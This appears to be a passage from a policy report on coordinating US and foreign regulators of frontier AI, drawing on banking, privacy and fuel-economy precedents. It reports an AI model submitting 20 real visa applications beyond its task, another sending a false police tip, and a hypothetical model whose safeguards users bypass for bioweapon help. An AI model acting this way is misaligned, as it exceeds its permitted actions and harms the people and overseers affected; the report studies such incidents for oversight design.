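None of the federal measures had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan lists no later action (2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators had their own draft bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

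*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Trahan has already changed her position on state law. On November 19 she published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act under which federal law would override only less protective state rules.

Someone would have to decide which rules are more protective, which can be hard. If a state required reports within 72 hours but only for incidents that injured people, while federal law allowed 15 days but covered every loss of control, each rule would be stricter in one way. Congress could avoid this problem by comparing the rules one duty at a time, so that a developer had to meet the shorter deadline and use the wider definition. President Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and could veto such a bill,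 and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

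## Ways to coordinate several regulators

Frontier developers will probably answer to several overseers whatever Congress does. The FRONTIER Act would leave a role for state attorneys general and private verifiers, and no American law can end the European Commission's oversight. Freeman and Rossi argue that better coordination can often solve the problems of shared authority, and that merging agencies does not.

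*Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) warns against confusing whether agencies share authority with whether they coordinate. A legislature that confuses the two might abolish a useful second regulator when the problem was that the agencies failed to coordinate.

Coordination can address four problems. A firm may choose the most lenient regulator, a risk may fall outside every agency's remit, agencies may duplicate each other's work, and each agency may do less because it expects the others to provide oversight. Some coordination tools fix one of these problems but make another worse.

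Freeman and Rossi's range of tools starts with consultation, which can bind an agency loosely or tightly.

| Tool | What an agency must do before it acts |
|---|---|
| Discretionary consultation | Nothing, though it may ask another agency's opinion |
| Mandatory consultation | Ask the other agency |
| Public response | Ask, and answer the advice in public |
| Default position | Follow the advice unless it can justify departing from it |
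| Concurrence | Get the other agency's consent |

Agencies can also sign agreements with each other or write rules jointly, and the White House can manage them from above.

American AI policy has mostly gone no further than requiring officials to consult one another. The NSA's director must consult other officials about which models the June executive order covers, and the FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to do the same before restricting a model. Neither has to follow the advice. A default-position rule would be stronger than consultation without giving anyone a veto. For example, if CAISI advised holding back a model, the secretary would have to do so or explain why not.

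### Taking the choice away

The simplest way to stop firms from shopping for a regulator is a rule that assigns them one. The rule works best when it depends on something a firm can't easily change, such as its size or where its customers live. Rules of this kind place large stablecoin issuers and large European banks under central supervisors.

Assignment rules create boundaries, some of which make little sense. Freeman and Rossi quote President Obama's joke that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. Some regulated parties, such as the designer of a stock index, can choose which side of a boundary they fall on. A rule can also send a firm to an agency that doesn't understand its business, as happened when AIG came under the Office of Thrift Supervision.

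A milder rule lets firms choose but stops them from leaving while they are in trouble. Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act bars a bank from swapping a national charter for a state one, or the reverse, while it is under a formal enforcement order or has signed an agreement to fix a significant problem. The bank can get an exception if three things happen:

1. The new federal supervisor sends the current regulator a plan for dealing with the problem.
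2. The current regulator does not object within 30 days.
3. The new supervisor carries out the plan after the switch.

When a bank applies to switch supervisors, Section 612 also requires its current federal supervisor to tell the new one about any investigation likely to produce an order soon, and to share the records. The ban might not have stopped Colonial Bank, which left while the OCC was still preparing a downgrade, but this duty would have given the new supervisor more warning. It might also have helped the OCC when it took on Vineyard Bank.

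The ban has had few hard tests, because American bank failures fell from 157 in 2010 to eight in 2015, which soon left few troubled banks that might have wanted to switch regulators. The ban also hurts a bank whose examiner is wrong, because the bank can't leave until that examiner's agency is satisfied or agrees to let it go.

AI legislation could easily copy this by letting a developer with an unresolved serious finding hire a second auditor but not dismiss the first. Listed American companies already face a weaker version of this rule when they change financial auditors. They must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the former auditor must state publicly whether it accepts the company's account. These requirements don't stop a company from looking for a more lenient auditor, but they let investors see when it might be doing so.

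### Common ratings and joint examinations

Congress created the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) in 1978 so that federal supervisors would examine banks using the same principles and forms. The next year, the council adopted a common rating scale, which later became CAMELS. These shared standards should reduce duplication and the advantage of moving to a more lenient agency.

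Examiners don't always apply a common scale in the same way, and federal examiners were still harsher than state ones decades later. But researchers could measure the difference only because both groups used the same scale. AI testers have no common scale. If CAISI described a model's cyber risk as moderate and Britain's AISI described it as high, an outsider could not tell whether they disagreed about the model or used the words differently.

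The bank agencies go further with very large loans that several banks share. Since 1977 their examiners have reviewed these loans together under the Shared National Credit Program, giving each loan one grade that applies at every bank holding part of it. A bank therefore can't report a loan as sound when another bank's supervisor has marked the same loan as bad. However, any mistake by the joint team is repeated across all the banks' supervisors. Joint examination also did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

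AI agencies should probably share definitions and report forms but run their own tests. Developers would avoid most of the paperwork, and the agencies could still catch each other's errors.

Agencies can also write rules together. By 2010 American carmakers faced fuel economy standards from one federal agency and separate greenhouse gas limits from the EPA and California. Cars emit less carbon dioxide mainly by burning less fuel, so all three were regulating much the same engineering. The two federal agencies issued matching standards in a joint rule, and California agreed to accept cars that met them. Such an agreement lasts only while the agencies want to keep it, and this one lasted until 2019, when the Trump administration moved to revoke California's authority to set its own limits.

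### Accepting another regulator's rules

The CFTC has an equivalence rule, as California's SB 53 does. The CFTC's version, *substituted compliance*, lets a foreign swap dealer registered in the United States follow its home country's rule, for example on risk management, if the CFTC has found that rule comparable. The CFTC made its first broad set of findings in December 2013, covering Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. The CFTC can still bring a case against a dealer that breaks the home rule.

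Equivalence saves firms from duplicating compliance work. It also weakens one motive for the London bookings that followed the American trading rules, since a firm has less reason to avoid a regulator that accepts rules the firm already follows. But if the regulator accepts a weaker rule as equivalent, firms can choose to follow the weaker rule, which is what the regulator wanted to prevent.

Deciding whether two sets of rules are equivalent can be hard. The United States and the EU argued for about three years over clearing houses, which collect collateral from traders in case they can't pay. For customers' futures, American rules generally required enough collateral to cover one day's losses on each customer's position. The EU required enough for two days but allowed a clearing house to offset the positions of a broker's different customers against each other.

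Suppose a broker has one customer who could lose $100 million in a day if prices fall, and another who could lose $80 million if they rise. The American method requires the sum, $180 million. The European method takes the difference, $20 million, and scales it up to cover two days. Typical price movements grow with the square root of time, so it requires about $20 million × √2, or $28 million. If both customers had bet on rising prices, the American method would still require $180 million, but the European method would require about $255 million.

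Neither rule is always stricter. In 2016 the European Commission accepted the American one-day method for customers' positions but required two days of cover for brokers' own positions. It also changed the EU's own rules that year to allow the one-day method.

AI tests will raise the same difficulty. One country might test a model for longer, while another gets access to a version with fewer safeguards. A regulator that wants to accept foreign tests should probably compare them with its own, one danger at a time, and do so again when the tests change.

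### Letting a second agency step in

Backstop authority lets one agency act when another has not. It mainly remedies slackening, though it can also prevent a de facto gap in oversight when the responsible agency neglects part of its job.

The FDIC can examine banks that it insures but does not supervise, and it can recommend that a bank's main supervisor take enforcement action. If the supervisor has not acted or offered an acceptable plan within 60 days, the FDIC's board can take the action itself in certain cases, such as when the bank is in an unsafe condition.

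Washington Mutual exposed a weakness in this arrangement. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC could send its own examiners into a bank supervised by another agency only if the bank was rated 3 or worse or posed an unusual risk to the insurance fund. The Office of Thrift Supervision rated Washington Mutual 2 and disputed the FDIC's claim that it posed such a risk, so a rating the FDIC doubted was a reason to keep its examiners out. In 2010 the agencies changed the agreement to give the FDIC freer access to the largest banks.

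A backstop for AI should likewise not depend on the first agency suspecting a problem. Better triggers would be a missed deadline, a serious incident, or the random selection of a model for checking.

Agencies may also be reluctant to overrule each other. In the 50 years to early 2023, the EPA used its power to override the Army Corps of Engineers on wetland permits only 14 times. The EPA may have been too timid, or its power may have worked as a deterrent, with the Corps refusing or changing the worst projects because it expected the EPA to block them.

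The Federation of American Scientists article on the June executive order suggests a gentler check on the NSA. Government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would independently assess the tests and the threshold, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take some time. These centres already have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for money. But they do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

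### Making sure that findings reach the right agency

An agency can take a second look at an incident only if it knows the incident happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent incident that several agencies might need to know about. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The department processed none of them.

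In response, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ordered developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately. A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for developers, including keeping evidence and notifying the government.

The guidance introduces a useful common definition of a "control incident", which occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed, whereas California requires a report of a harmless incident only in narrow circumstances. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, which could reveal a recurring weakness before it causes an accident.

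But a developer can ignore voluntary guidance. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export control bureau has authority to require incident reports. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would sort reports by severity and send each one to a group responsible for that kind of danger: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. Each group would agree in advance on its first steps, such as isolating a system from the network. If reports were simply shared, five agencies could all receive the same one and each assume that another would act on it. Giving each report to a responsible group addresses this problem. The clearinghouse would start as a voluntary pilot, so at first it would receive only the reports that developers chose to submit.

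A detailed incident report, covering which safeguards failed and what engineers knew, would help other developers avoid the same mistake, but Hoefer points out that it could also help someone sue the company. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes names from the reports and has no power to punish the pilots. The aviation regulator generally does not use these reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes. AI developers could report near-misses to a body like CAISI on similar terms, while still having to report serious incidents to agencies that can fine them.

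Even mandatory sharing doesn't help until the developer notices the problem. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a 72-hour deadline that started at detection would not have shortened it much.

### A lead agency that its peers can overrule

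The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the largest test of a lead agency with an appeal. Before it took effect in May 2018, companies could face separate and sometimes conflicting decisions from national privacy authorities. Under the GDPR, a case that crosses borders works as follows:

1. The authority in the country of the company's main establishment, usually its European headquarters, leads the investigation.
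2. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board decides the point. All the national authorities have a vote, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if they can't reach that in time.
4. The lead authority issues the final decision and must follow the Board's ruling.

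Companies could influence which regulator took the lead. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million, less than eight months after activists complained. France could act because Google's Irish office did not yet have the power to make the relevant decisions, so Google had no main establishment in the EU. Google gave its Irish office responsibility for European users' data that same month, and the Irish authority became its lead regulator.

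Many large technology companies, including Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, also had their European headquarters in Ireland. Most had gone there for tax and other business reasons, so this is weak evidence that they were shopping for a lenient privacy regulator. Still, their choice made one small country responsible for much of the industry, and that country had a good economic reason to keep them happy.

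The Irish authority's record is mixed. By May 2025 it had announced more than €4 billion in GDPR fines, far more than any other country's regulator. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98 percent of the major European cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved, a figure the authority disputed. Some of the largest fines were also as high as they were because other countries' authorities had objected to Ireland's draft decisions.

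| Case | Ireland's draft | Final fine after the Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram advertising, January 2023 | Less than €60 million | €390 million |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, May 2023 | No fine | €1.2 billion |

This is strong evidence that an appeal to peer regulators can correct a lenient lead agency. The Board also told the Irish regulator to investigate Facebook and Instagram further. The regulator argued in court that the Board had no power to do this, and lost in January 2025.

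However, the appeal had a serious weakness because the other authorities could object only once Ireland had produced a draft, and they had little control over how long that took. The complaints behind the January 2023 fines dated from the day the GDPR took effect, more than four and a half years earlier. Burns had warned about this kind of leniency by delay in American banking. The GDPR has an urgent procedure for other authorities, but it is meant for temporary measures and they rarely used it.

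French officials sometimes avoided the system. Rules on cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's device, come from a separate law with no lead authority. France used that law to fine Google €100 million in 2020 and €150 million in 2021 without waiting for Ireland.

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up GDPR cases. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases, and must send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues. The rules apply only from April 2027, so the deadlines are untested. Even 15 months would be far too long for a decision about releasing an AI model, which might be obsolete within a year.

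### What councils can do

A council of agency heads can find gaps that no single agency notices and stop agencies from giving firms conflicting instructions, but its usefulness depends on what happens when the members disagree.

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, created in 2010, has ten voting members. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary, it can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. This power was a response to companies like AIG. The council has used it on AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. A court overturned the MetLife decision in 2016. The council released GE Capital after the company had sold most of its business, and by October 2018 it had also released AIG and Prudential.

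The council can also recommend a rule to an agency, which must then adopt it or a similar one, or explain why it won't. In 2012 the chair of the SEC could not get enough votes to reform money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council proposed its own recommendations that November, and the SEC adopted a reform in 2014. The council's pressure was probably not the only cause, but the case is a good example of how other regulators can push a stalled agency.

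A council's willingness to use its powers can change with each administration. Mehta notes that this council tightened its approach to choosing companies in 2023, and in 2026 proposed reversing part of that change.

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which began in 2020, is much weaker by design and has no legal powers of its own. Its members are the regulators for competition, communications, privacy and finance. In 2024 it opened a one-year pilot that let companies ask a question that concerned more than one regulator and get a single informal answer.

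This kind of forum is useful when regulators have different aims. Google planned to remove tracking cookies from its Chrome browser, which might have improved privacy but hurt rival advertising companies. The competition and privacy regulators worked on the plan together, and in 2022 Google made binding promises to the competition regulator about how it would proceed. The forum is cheap and probably reduces duplication and confusion, but it can't force a member to act, and the AI Security Institute is not a member.

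### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House announced its own AI council on October 4, 2026, called the Super Intelligence Force after President Trump's preferred term for AI. The council has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend how the federal government should respond.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs Trump's AI task force. Its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and the investor David Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026).

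The Force's stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). It has shown no sign of having its own legal powers. Its leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late incident reports, but the leaders would have to rely on their own agencies to punish anyone. For example, the FTC could sue a company that had deceived the public, and the Pentagon could stop buying from it.

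At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The 120 days run from that meeting to mid-February 2027. Stan reported that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, and that Michael would design a system for developers to report incidents.

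The Force is also meant to put into practice an accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), the NSA's former AI chief Vinh Nguyen expects the Force to let the companies set up a self-regulatory body and to offer that body voluntary guidance. The Force might then consider whether the government needs further powers. Clayton knows this model well from overseeing FINRA as SEC chair.

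The Force's members don't include CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which normally helps operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure protect their systems. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the Force could struggle to work with those operators without CISA. CISA did help write the October guidance on incidents, and Verdict lists it as a member of Gold Eagle, a coalition that finds and repairs software flaws under the June executive order. But it isn't part of the group in which senior officials set priorities, so the Force may overlook practical problems that CISA would have raised.

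Clayton was going to run the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, but *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that Cairncross was leaving. Clayton will lead the cyber office temporarily while Cairncross's nominated successor, Kirsten Davies, waits for Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Having one person run two offices and the council that coordinates them may speed up decisions, but it also removes someone who might disagree.

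Freeman and Rossi favour strong presidential leadership because a president has the motive and the means to make agencies cooperate. They thought existing political and legal checks were enough to prevent abuse, but the White House's silencing of CAISI in May 2026 is a reason to be less confident in those checks. Congress could write coordination into law instead, but Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that this can blur the lines of accountability within the executive branch and insulate agencies from the president. That is a drawback for most policy, but some insulation might be desirable for a body that tests AI models.

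### One model, three agencies

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that agencies A, B and C may all examine. A tests it and finds nothing wrong. B then discovers that users can bypass the model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. C has not started its examination. If the developer can choose which agency oversees it, it can rely on A's approval and release the model.

| Mechanism | What changes after B finds the fault | What can still go wrong |
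|---|---|---|
| Overseer assigned by rule | The developer must fix the fault if the rule chose B | If the rule chose A, B may have no say |
| No switching while in trouble | A developer that started with B can't move to A | It does nothing if the developer started with A |
| Joint examination | A and B look at the evidence together and give one answer | B might have used A's test and missed the fault |
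| Equivalence | A's approval counts with B unless B can withdraw its recognition | B may never test the model |
| Backstop authority | B can act if A misses a deadline | The developer may release the model before the deadline |
| Compulsory sharing | A can repeat its test and C knows where to look | Nobody has to stop the release |
| Lead agency with an appeal | If A leads and proposes approval, B can object and force a vote | A can delay, or B can lose the vote |
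| Council without powers | The agency heads can press A to reconsider | A can refuse |

If agency A approves a model and agency B finds a serious fault in it, A's approval should not simply cancel B's finding. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models have a serious fault, and each agency independently catches 60 percent of faults and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound models. B would flag and A would clear 12 of the faulty models (50 × 0.6 × 0.4) and about 86 of the sound ones (950 × 0.1 × 0.9). A model with this split result therefore has about a 12 percent chance of having a serious fault, more than twice the 5 percent chance for an untested model.

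C's opinion would now be very valuable. If C also finds the fault, the chance that it is real rises to about 46 percent, and if C clears the model, the chance falls to about 6 percent. These figures hold only if C does its own test instead of copying A's.

A good procedure for this case would combine several of the mechanisms. All three agencies would have authority over the model, so the developer could not rely on A alone. Each would file its own report before seeing the others', and B's finding would then pause the release for 14 days while C ran a different test. One named official would have to decide before the pause ended, and any of the three agencies could appeal.

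The pause would delay about seven sound models for every faulty one. A 14-day delay would cost the developer in the earlier example about $96 million in revenue, so delaying sound models would cost developers roughly $680 million for each faulty model held back. That price is reasonable if the fault could help someone start an epidemic, but far too high if it only makes a chatbot give bad tax advice. The law should therefore limit automatic pauses to a short list of catastrophic dangers.
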